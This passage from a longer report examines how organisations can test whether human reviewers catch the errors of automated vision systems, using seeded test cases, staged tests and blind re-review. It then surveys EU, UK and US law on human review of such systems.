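| Total work | 2.7 hours | 18 hours |
| Paid hours | 10 | 30 |
| Wasted guard visits | 160 | 30 |
| Intruders missed | 20 | 8 |

The staff are busy for 60% of their paid time, which leaves room for breaks and for alerts that arrive in bunches. A guard sets off about 22 seconds later than before when the first reviewer is sure, and several minutes later when that reviewer is unsure.

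The last two figures in the right-hand column are guesses, and the firm would have to test the new desk to learn the real ones. If the guesses are right, 20 extra paid hours prevent 130 wasted visits, or about nine minutes of desk time per visit. If guards and reviewers earn the same hourly wage, the redesign would then pay for itself as long as a wasted visit takes a guard more than nine minutes, even without counting the 12 extra intruders. If it prevented only 20 wasted visits, each would have to take a guard an hour for the firm to break even.

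A firm that can't afford more staff can still remove the score and the penalties and give its one operator the clip and the list of expected visitors. At 20 seconds an alert, reviewing would take 6 hours 40 minutes of a ten-hour night. The operator would have no second reviewer, and alerts would queue whenever a storm set off many cameras at once, so the firm should also try to reduce false alarms at the cameras that cause the most.

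## Testing whether the oversight works

The case for redesigning the security firm's alert desk rested on two guesses, one about wasted guard visits and one about missed intruders. The firm will soon know whether the first guess is right, because guards report what they find. It can't check the second guess from its ordinary records, because a dismissed intruder is logged the same way as a dismissed fox. To count missed intruders, the firm needs cases with known answers, first in a test before launch and then in the reviewers' normal work.

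### Before launch

The test should use the software's own errors rather than average images. The firm can run the software on recordings from its customers' sites and work out what was there, preferably from guards' reports or other cameras. It might collect 200 correct alerts, 200 false alarms and 100 intruders that the software missed. The images should be new to the reviewers. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes a test in which 124 airport screeners judged 128 images. Half the images contained a prohibited item, and none of these items came from the airport's training system.

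One group of reviewers judges half the cases with the software's output on the screen and the other half without it, and a second group does the reverse. The firm can then separate the effect of the output from the difficulty of the cases. It should shuffle images that triggered alerts and images where the software missed an intruder together with ordinary images, so that reviewers can't guess what the software decided.

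The first two columns below show hypothetical results from a test with equal numbers of real and false alerts. A normal night brings 60 real alerts and 1,140 false ones, so the last two columns apply the same rates to those numbers.

| Who decides | False alarms rejected | Real alerts confirmed | Wasted visits per night | Intruders found per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, acting on every alert | 0 of 200 | 200 of 200 | 1,140 | 60 |
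| Software, acting on scores above 90 | 172 of 200 | 133 of 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Reviewer without the output | 180 of 200 | 170 of 200 | 114 | 51 |
| Reviewer with the output | 150 of 200 | 190 of 200 | 285 | 57 |

The reviewer who can't see the software's output finds more intruders and causes fewer wasted visits than the software does at a threshold of 90. A reviewer who can see it finds six more intruders a night than one who can't, but causes 171 more wasted visits. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a burglary and a visit cost, but the firm would not know it had this choice without the test.

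Reviewers might find 70 of the 100 missed intruders without the software's output, but only 45 when the screen shows "no alert". In that case, a second person watching the same cameras could catch many of the intruders the software misses, but only if that person can't see what the software decided.

These results will probably be too optimistic about misses, because intruders are much rarer at work than in the test.

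Published standards give an operator little help with such a test. Edakoth and colleagues point out that the ISO/IEC 19795 series, the international standards for testing biometric systems, concentrates on the accuracy of the algorithm. One part covers the staff who attend a system, but none covers the people who review its matches. Guidelines from a forensic working group do define the facial reviewer's job, but separately from the algorithm and with a focus on procedure. A police force could therefore buy certified software and follow the guidelines without anyone having measured how many errors get past the software and its reviewers together. Gaube and colleagues warn that standard evaluation methods may be inadequate for human oversight in general, and that legal requirements for oversight are hard to turn into testable criteria.

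### At launch

Before the system goes live, the firm should rehearse the whole procedure, including the parts that involve no judgement about images. It can send a test alert, cancel it, and check that everyone who received the alert also sees the cancellation. It can also leave an alert unanswered to see whether the backup responds, and send ten times the usual number of alerts for half an hour. Testing people's accuracy on single images would not have revealed the weaknesses at Kenwood High School, where the reviewers judged the image correctly, or in San Francisco, where the trouble began when too many cars sent requests for help at once.

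The software can then run for a few weeks alongside the existing arrangement without anyone acting on its alerts. After that, the firm can switch over a few sites and have a second person review every case there without seeing the first person's decision, which gives the firm a baseline.

The firm should also write down beforehand which results would stop the launch, as the MASAI researchers did for interval cancers. Otherwise, people who have already paid for a system will be tempted to justify accepting a poor result.

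### Seeded tests at airports

A seeded test is a case with a known answer that an operator adds to a reviewer's normal work. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces the idea to at least 1964, when the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed it for radar operators and industrial inspectors. Airports now use it more than anyone else, under the name threat image projection.

An airport X-ray machine adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the images of some passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately reveals whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the bag's image again without the addition, in case the bag also contains a real threat. If it wasn't, staff search the bag. The system records each fictional threat as detected or missed.

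Airport screeners detect most of the fake threat images inserted into baggage X-rays as tests. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports a detection rate of 88% at one European airport and cites rates of about 80% to 90% from earlier studies.

Until recently there was little evidence that these scores measured anything useful. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The study first measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck. About 100 fictional threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, if the threats were hard enough that screeners missed at least a tenth of them.

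A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication, but Buser and colleagues cite advice to reach at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for an individual. They found that reliability grows with the number of tests as a standard formula predicts:

new reliability = k × old reliability ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

Here k is how many times longer the new test is. If a test with 100 threats has a reliability of 0.7, a screener would need about 170 threats to reach 0.8 and about 390 to reach 0.9.

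Collecting that many takes time, since the screeners saw an average of about 1,650 fictional threats each, or 34 a month if they all worked there for the full four years. By the same formula, a score based on 34 threats has a reliability of only 0.44. A screener who really detects 88% of threats would score below 80% about one month in ten by chance. Many authorities act on these scores. In the United States, managers must check them every month and send anyone below a target for more training, according to *Aviation Security*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. The target is secret, so outsiders can't work out how many screeners are retrained because of chance.

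Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with results from nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored better on fictional threats were more likely to detect the real items. An earlier study found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another, so this much larger comparison is the best evidence so far that seeded tests measure screeners' ability to detect real threats.

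### Objections to seeded tests

Some fictional threats look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of them, and the screeners considered 34% unrealistic. Some bombs seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and some guns lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put one. The problem was much more common for loose items in a tray (65%) than for bags (8%). If screeners learn to look for such flaws, their scores will be too high and they may miss real threats, which don't have these flaws.

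The effect of clumsy editing now seems small. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 other screeners searched the same images. They detected about 6.5 percentage points more threats when the threat lay at an odd angle to everything around it, but only about one image in six had this flaw. Without it, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. This correction does not cover guns in implausible places, however, so the miss rate for well-hidden weapons could be considerably higher.

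An alert desk can mostly avoid the problem. Its reviewers never see the real scene, so the operator can replay genuine old alerts without editing them. The operator can also replay false alarms to test whether reviewers reject them, whereas a system that adds threats to real bags measures only misses. For airports, *Test and Evaluation Plan* (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000) proposed a direct check that compared how screeners performed on real and fictional threats.

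Seeding also makes targets more common, and people find common targets more easily. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), 32 students searched for rare letters among similar ones. They found 68% of the letters in ordinary trials alone and 76% when the researchers mixed in extra trials that always contained one. False alarms did not rise significantly. Seeding can improve detection as well as measure it, but the measured rate may not last if the operator stops seeding. The experiment added one extra trial for every three ordinary ones, far more than an airport would. If the intruder desk seeded 2% of its alerts with real intruders, the share of alerts showing intruders would rise only from 5% to about 7%.

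A more serious objection is that staff learn the test set. In another of the experiments, people searched for two kinds of letter, but the extra trials contained only one of them. They got better at finding that one and no better at finding the other. Similarly, if a desk seeds only examples of men climbing fences, its reviewers may get better at spotting those but nothing else. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied had two libraries of about 1,000 images each, showing each threat from four angles, and replaced at least a tenth of the images every year. US officials told GAO that they might remove images that nearly everyone detects and re-examine those that people often miss, in case the images are unrealistically hard. Re-examining missed images needs care, because removing hard but realistic ones raises scores without improving performance.

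Airports seed fake threats because real ones almost never occur. When a person oversees software, the seeded cases should likewise be ones whose correct answer is rare. At the intruder desk, where 95% of alerts are false, these are alerts that show an intruder. Where 98% of alerts are correct, as with some live face recognition, they are false alarms. The system must also intercept the response to a seeded case, so that no guard sets off and no officer stops a stranger because of a test.

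Seeded tests can stop without anyone noticing. GAO found that nearly 14% of US airports sent in no results in 2013. Officials blamed new X-ray machines on which the test software didn't work, and older ones whose results staff had to copy by hand. An operator should therefore track how many seeded cases each reviewer sees, as well as how many they catch.

### Staged tests and blind re-review

A seeded alert tests only the reviewer. To test the software and the reviewer together, the operator has to put a real target in front of the camera. The security firm can pay someone to climb a customer's fence, and a road authority can have a driver pass one of its cameras in a closed lane while holding a dummy phone.

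Covert tests need testers whom the staff don't recognise. In 2015 the Transportation Security Administration, which screens passengers at US airports, hired a contractor to repeat covert tests that local officials had been running at 40 airports. Screeners did worse against the contractor, according to the Government Accountability Office. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, since some airports had struggled to find testers whom screeners didn't know. The gap narrowed after headquarters shared the contractor's findings with the airports.

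Seeded and staged cases contain only the errors that somebody thought of. To find others, the operator should have a second person review a random sample of ordinary cases, including confirmed alerts, dismissed alerts and images the software discarded. That person should see the cases in random order, without the software's output or the first reviewer's decision.

Discarded images are the hardest to sample usefully. In the million-image example, the 998,910 discards contain ten missed targets, so a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including even one. The operator can do better by also reviewing the discards that scored just below the threshold. If eight of the ten misses are among the 10,000 highest-scoring discards, a person reviewing those would see all eight. The other two, which received very low scores, would probably stay hidden. Staged tests are the practical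 way to learn about such misses.

The second reviewer makes mistakes too. A reviewer who wrongly sees a target in 1% of empty images would report about 100 "misses" in a random sample of 10,000 discards, when the true number is probably zero. Another person should check every apparent miss, with more time and other evidence, before the operator counts it.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose reviewers catch 90 of 100 seeded errors. The usual approximation for the margin of error is

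margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the share caught and n the number of cases. This gives 5.9 percentage points, so the true catch rate is probably between 84% and 96%. (A more exact method gives 82% to 95%.) If reviewers miss none of 100, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is clearly wrong. A better question is how high the miss rate could be and still leave a 5% chance of seeing no misses. The answer is close to 3 ÷ n, or 3%.

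| Seeded cases | Likely range if reviewers catch 90% | Possible miss rate if they miss none |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 82% to 98% | 6% |
| 100 | 84% to 96% | 3% |
| 400 | 87% to 93% | 0.75% |
| 1,000 | 88% to 92% | 0.3% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. Comparisons need even more. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a screen design with a 90% catch rate and one with an 80% catch rate, the operator needs about 200 cases for each. These have to be different cases, because showing the same three images to 100 people measures how people respond to those images and gives little information about how they would respond to others.

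Real errors are often too few to test whether oversight works. Even if London's officers had caught all ten of the false alerts from a year of live face recognition, their true miss rate could have been as high as 26%. A school's gun detector may go years without a real gun in view. Seeding the alerts with test cases whose answers are known provides data much faster. If a reviewer handles 400 alerts a night and 2% are seeded, they review eight test cases a night and reach 100 in about two weeks.

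### Reading the logs

An override rate, the share of the machine's outputs that reviewers reject, does not by itself show how well they catch errors. Suppose two teams each review 1,000 alerts and correctly reject 20, an override rate of 2%. If the software made 22 errors in the first team's alerts and 200 in the second's, the first team missed 2 errors and the second missed 180.

Seeded false alarms tell them apart, because the first desk will catch about 90% of them and the second about 10%. They also allow an estimate of how often the software is wrong. If reviewers rarely reject a correct alert, then

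software's error rate ≈ override rate ÷ catch rate

which gives 2% ÷ 0.9 = 2.2% for the first desk and 2% ÷ 0.1 = 20% for the second. The estimate is only as good as the seeded cases. If they are easier to catch than the software's real errors, the true error rate is higher.

Decision times are just as ambiguous. A fast reviewer may be skilled or not looking, and a slow one may be careful or have harder cases. Airport screeners typically spend three to five seconds on an image and still catch most fictional threats, according to *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals*. The operator should compare how quickly and how accurately people answer the same seeded cases. A reviewer who dismisses a ten-second clip after three seconds, however, has not watched it all.

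Differences between reviewers are easy to overinterpret because some arise by chance. If 20 reviewers all have a true catch rate of 90% and each sees 100 seeded errors, the lowest scorer will typically catch about 84%. The operator needs to retest that person before deciding that they need retraining. To compare performance across hours of the shift, the operator can pool all reviewers' results and assign seeded cases to hours at random. Otherwise, if reviewers agree with the software less often at 4 a.m., the cause might be tiredness or just darker pictures and more false alarms.

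Equal override rates for different demographic groups can conceal unequal protection. Suppose face recognition software makes 10 false matches per 1,000 alerts for one group and 100 per 1,000 for another, and reviewers reject 1% of alerts in both. If all the rejections are correct, reviewers have caught every false match in the first group and only a tenth of those in the second. The operator needs enough seeded false matches from each group to compare catch rates. It also needs enough true matches from each group to check whether reviewers wrongly reject them more often for one group.

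### Deciding what to change

The operator first has to decide whether to require proof that the oversight works or proof that it fails. If the required catch rate is at least 85%, a result of 90 out of 100 is inconclusive, because the likely range starts at 84%. Before launch, the whole range should be above the minimum, since delay is usually less serious than harm. Once the system is running, it makes sense to retrain an individual only when the whole range is below the minimum, because otherwise many competent people will fail by chance. A shortfall across the whole team is more dangerous and justifies extra checks during further testing.

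| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| One reviewer is clearly below the minimum and colleagues are not | Retrain that person, and retest before they return |
| Most reviewers miss the same kind of error | Show them better evidence or fix the software; retraining alone is unlikely to help |
| Catch rates fall when the queue is long | Add staff or send people fewer cases |
| Staged tests or sampled discards reveal too many misses, mostly just below the threshold | Lower the threshold, if staff can handle the extra alerts |
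| Misses score far below the threshold | Have someone judge images independently, or improve the software |
| Reviewers can't recognise the errors even with plenty of time | Move the check to someone who has other evidence |
| Reviewer and software together do more harm than the software alone | Move people from single decisions to audits, where the law allows it |
| The whole arrangement does more harm than the one it replaced, even after repairs | Withdraw the system |

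European airports already apply a version of the first rule. Under EU regulation, screeners who score below a minimum on fictional threats must take further training and pass a test before they screen again, according to Riz à Porta and colleagues.

After any change of threshold or software version, the operator has to repeat the test and replace the old seeded cases.

Withdrawal can be partial. In a hospital example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist overrides a single wrong output, a committee limits the software to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead suspends it for the conditions it handles badly and reports the problem to the vendor. The security firm could likewise switch off alerts only from the cameras that cause most of its errors.

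Some findings justify suspending a system without waiting for a larger sample. One is that people can still act on an alert after a reviewer has cancelled it. Another is a serious, irreversible harm that the review should have prevented and that could happen again the next day. Operators should also suspend a system that can cause such harm if they cannot measure how many errors get past the reviewers. Someone needs the authority to suspend the system without asking the people whose budget or reputation depends on it, and a working fallback, such as guards making regular rounds, needs to be ready.

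## What the law requires of human review

The security firm could measure how many intruders its reviewers miss, but few laws would require it to. Legislators have mostly specified who must review an automated result and what powers that person needs, but not how many errors the reviewer must catch. The European Union has some of the most detailed rules, although most of them do not apply yet.

### The EU's AI Act

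The AI Act of 2024 divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include face recognition that identifies people at a distance and much of the software that reads medical scans. A deployer can't avoid these duties by adding a reviewer. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose.

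The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. These requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate".

The powers to reverse an output and stop the system are the easiest to check, because an inspector can test the controls. Stopping the system must also leave it in a safe state, which is harder for a machine that moves than for one that issues fines.

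Article 14's requirements for understanding and interpretation are much vaguer. The police software that rated Robert Dillon a 93% match might have come with a manual explaining that a match score is not the chance that the person is the culprit. Article 14 does not specify whether a manual is enough, or how many officers have to interpret the score correctly.

The duty on automation bias is the most unusual of the five. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes the Act as probably the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and finds little in its drafting history to explain why it names only this one. The Act requires providers to make overseers aware of the bias, but not to reduce it. Awareness alone may achieve little. In the experiment with images of cells, a warning about the AI's errors made little difference while people were using the AI.

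Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the duty falls on the wrong party. The provider has to enable awareness of the bias, but the bias arises at the deployer, where managers set the workload and the time for each case. The duty would be hard to enforce too, because a regulator would need to know the right answer to prove that an overseer was wrong to follow the machine, and for many decisions nobody knows it.

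The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires deployers to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. It doesn't define how much competence is necessary. An employer could easily have called the Australian passport officers who did no better than students at comparing faces competent, because they held the job, used the system and practised daily.

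Article 26 is stricter when a deployer has reason to think that a system presents a risk even if staff follow the instructions. The deployer must then suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. A seeded test that revealed many missed errors could trigger this duty. A deployer that wants to keep using its system therefore has a reason not to run the test.

### Two people for each identification

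The AI Act's most concrete rule on review covers remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, usually without their taking part. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule does not cover passport gates that only check whether travellers are who they claim to be, or software that detects objects such as phones or guns.

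How much the second person adds depends on what "separately" means. Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, allows both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator (text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). It also suggests that having the system log the two checks automatically could be enough, but a log can't show whether the second person made up their own mind. A second reviewer who often goes along with the first catches far fewer errors than one who judges independently. To get the full benefit of a second review, a deployer has to hide the first answer from the second reviewer, whether or not the law requires it.

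The two-person rule also has a large exception. EU or national law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it considers the rule disproportionate, even though their mistakes can lead to an arrest or a deportation. The exemption makes some sense for an officer in the street with a few seconds to act. It is harder to justify for a search after a crime, when a colleague could check the match the next morning.

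Other safeguards remain for searches after a crime. Police looking for a particular suspect must request authorisation from a court or an independent authority within 48 hours, unless they are making a first identification from objective facts linked to the offence. They must document each use, and they may not take a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone "based solely on" the system's output. The word "solely" leaves a gap, because a witness who picks the software's lookalike from a lineup seems to add evidence but may only have noticed the same resemblance that the software did.

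The Act has prohibited police from using live face recognition in public places since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. It allows exceptions, for example to find a missing person or prevent a terrorist attack.

### When the EU's duties apply

The duties on high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the European Union postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

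| System | When the duties on human oversight apply |
|---|---|
| Remote face recognition and other uses listed in the Act | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Cars | Not directly; vehicle legislation has to adopt corresponding requirements |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

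A system counts as older if the provider put the first unit of that model on the market before the relevant date. If a model of scan-reading software was already on sale before August 2028 and its design had not changed significantly, a private clinic could therefore buy it in 2029 without taking on these duties, though medical device law would still apply.

In the meantime, deployers have a general duty to promote AI literacy among their staff. The same regulation weakened this duty, so deployers must now take measures to support staff in developing AI literacy but do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

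The European Commission has not yet explained what adequate oversight is. In May 2026 it published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. They had been due in February, and it was unclear at publication when the Commission would finalise them, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The Commission promises further guidelines on the duties themselves in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). None of these guidelines will be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

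Technical standards will matter more to providers, because the law presumes that a system complies if it meets an official harmonised standard. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on providers' quality management, and were still developing the rest. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on automation bias and to hold both providers and deployers accountable. If the standards bodies agree, they could specify what "effective" oversight requires, which Article 14 does not do.

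Until more standards appear, deployers in the EU have to look mainly to data protection law, which already applies.

### Decisions without a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the first two, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision. A separate directive sets a similar rule for police.

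Baum and Laux point out that lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a human in the loop, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires someone who can correct the system. A reviewer may satisfy the first rule but not the second. For example, an officer who must sign every fine is in the loop, but can do little to correct the system if the screen shows only a name and a score.

Human review must be more than a token gesture to satisfy Article 22 of the GDPR, according to guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on credit scores produced by SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender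 formally decides whether to grant the loan. By the same reasoning, a face match could count as the decision if shop staff almost always eject the person identified.

The EDPS recommends a similar approach. Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, it advises deployers to presume that the system is deciding by itself and add effective oversight. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to predict reoffending. Officers made the final decisions on custody and rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool's assessment.

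Britain has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". The Act does not define the phrase, but it requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and it lets ministers make regulations on what counts. It also allows many more automated decisions, as long as people can find out about them, contest them and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including biometric data that identifies someone, so whether human involvement is meaningful still matters for face recognition.

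The ICO's guidance on AI and data protection, which predates the Act, says that for review to be meaningful, reviewers should weigh up and interpret the recommendation, consider all available input data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. This comes closer than the Act to describing a good review, but it covers the reviewer's conduct and not the result. A conscientious reviewer could do all of it and still accept one in five of the hardest false matches, as the volunteers tested by Edakoth and colleagues did.

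The campaign group Statewatch argues that the Act weakened safeguards on police use of data by easing the rules on automated decisions and removing a logging requirement. Police can now delay some safeguards, for instance to avoid obstructing an investigation, if a person reconsiders the decision as soon as practicable. That reconsideration may come too late for someone officers have already stopped in the street.

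### Britain's planned law on police biometrics

On 4 November 2026 the British government announced that it would write a law specifically for police face recognition. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises an independent watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. It also promises independent testing of the technology for bias, a statutory code of practice for police and a separate code for businesses. The government's fuller response to its consultation adds that the watchdog will take over and expand the work of existing oversight bodies.

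The announcement's only reference to human review comes from Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who expressed confidence in live recognition "with a real police officer making the final decision". The announcement sets no standard for that decision. The promised bias tests would also need to include reviewers, because testing the software alone can't show how many false matches lead to a stop or an arrest.

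During the consultation, William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, had wanted the law to go further and prevent policing from being "reduced to the automated execution of algorithmic outputs", as The Stack reported. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the plans but asked what "meaningful oversight" would look like in practice and whether the new body would have enough resources. He had also seen police forces run live deployments in different ways. The answers may come in the Police Reform Bill, which he was still waiting to see.

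The ICO supports clearer rules but wants data protection law to stay central (*Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework*, 2026). If that law does stay central, police will have to comply with the new code and also meet the test of meaningful human involvement. Parliament could make this easier by using the code to define what the test requires for a face match, for example that a second officer compare the photographs without knowing the first officer's answer.

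### Federal and state rules in the United States

The United States has no general law on human review of AI. For federal agencies, the main rules are in memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and give affected people a way to appeal. They must also ensure suitable human oversight and, where feasible, a fail-safe. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply or stop using the system, but allowed their chief AI officers to grant waivers.

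The memorandum does not define suitable oversight, and it does not bind the local police forces that arrested Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff. Some states have partly filled this gap. Washington State passed a law in 2020 that requires "meaningful human review" when a public agency uses face recognition for decisions with legal effects, such as those on housing or criminal justice. The law defines this as review by one or more people who have had the training it prescribes and have the authority to change the decision. Colorado adopted a similar rule in 2022.

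Washington's definition is clearer than the federal one about who can review a decision, but a trained officer with full authority could approve every match and still satisfy it. The state also requires agencies to test the software in operational conditions before using it for such decisions. An agency could include its reviewers in that test at little extra cost. The federal rules are stronger on monitoring and appeals, which can expose errors that a reviewer has missed.

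Specific prohibitions are easier to enforce than either definition. Washington police may not treat a face match as the sole basis for probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. Detroit's 2024 settlement with Robert Williams also rules out an arrest based only on a lineup that directly follows a match. A defence lawyer can check the case file to see whether police obeyed. San Francisco avoided the question of adequate review in 2019 by banning its own departments from using face recognition.

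### Weapons that identify targets

Weapons rules use similar language for decisions that nobody can reverse. A US Defense Department directive requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve each target. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a United Nations arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. Experts have two years to draft a text, as The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), but governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has resisted binding rules. The drafters will have to decide how much time and information a person needs. Someone with five seconds to approve a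 target on a blurred image is in the loop, but has little chance of noticing that the software has mistaken a civilian vehicle for a military one.

### Whether people can do what the law asks

The legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green thinks that most such rules wrongly assume people can judge an algorithm's output and correct its errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that all depended on this ability, and argued from the experimental evidence that people mostly lack it. Some of the policies restricted decisions made without a person, some protected the person's discretion to overrule the algorithm, and some required human involvement to be meaningful.

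He then argues that when a law requires oversight that people cannot provide, a government can adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm and point to the human reviewer as protection. The public gets a false sense of security, and the agency and vendor can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. An ineffective safeguard may then be worse than none, because without it the agency would have had to defend the algorithm itself.

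British policing offers some support for this second step. When police leaders disclosed the bias in the national database's algorithm, they pointed to training and human checks. But inspectors later found that some investigators did not know they had to corroborate a match.

The first step in Green's argument is too sweeping for vision systems. Radiologists in the MASAI trial rejected most of the false alarms among the highest-risk scans, and airport screeners found most of the bombs that a detector had missed. These people had specialist training, good images and enough time. Green's claim fits other operators much better, such as the safety driver in Tempe or someone who has to clear a backlog of alerts caused by fog, at 4.5 seconds each. Laws that require "human oversight" without specifying the conditions don't distinguish between these two groups.

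One reply to Green is to keep the mandates but require measurements showing that the oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on how well the oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff attended a course, but it would not distinguish reviewers who catch 90% of the software's errors from reviewers who catch 10%.

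The EU's minimum scores for airport screeners show that a performance requirement is feasible. Vision systems are well suited to one because an operator can collect images with known answers, which partly meets Laux and Ruschemeier's objection that regulators often can't establish the correct decision. The objection about cost is harder to meet. Even a rough estimate of reviewers' performance takes about 100 seeded cases, and a small shop would struggle to assemble that many false matches. Providers or regulators could supply shared test images, but each deployer would still have to test its own reviewers, since their time, training and screens differ.

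Green proposes shifting the burden from individual reviewers to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the case, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without democratic approval.

Several of the worst failures support him, because no reviewer could have prevented them. Uber chose to put one operator in each car instead of two, Baltimore County's school system sent unverified gun alerts to people who could call the police, and only Waymo could decide how many cars to keep on the road when its assistants fell behind.

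Oversight by institutions can also be nominal. In 2020, England's exam regulator used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Queensland's camera programme had an oversight board, but the transport minister did not give the system's error rates to a member of parliament who asked for them. Oversight by Britain's new watchdog could also be nominal if it inspects policies and training records without asking forces how many false matches their officers catch.

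An institution also cannot replace the person who looks at an individual case. No approval process would have revealed that Trevis Williams was eight inches taller than the man police were looking for. A better law would require the deployer to show that its reviewers catch such errors, and would let a regulator check. If the deployer could not show this for decisions that do serious harm, it would have to change the arrangement or stop using the system. Under most current rules, it can keep using the system with the same reviewer.
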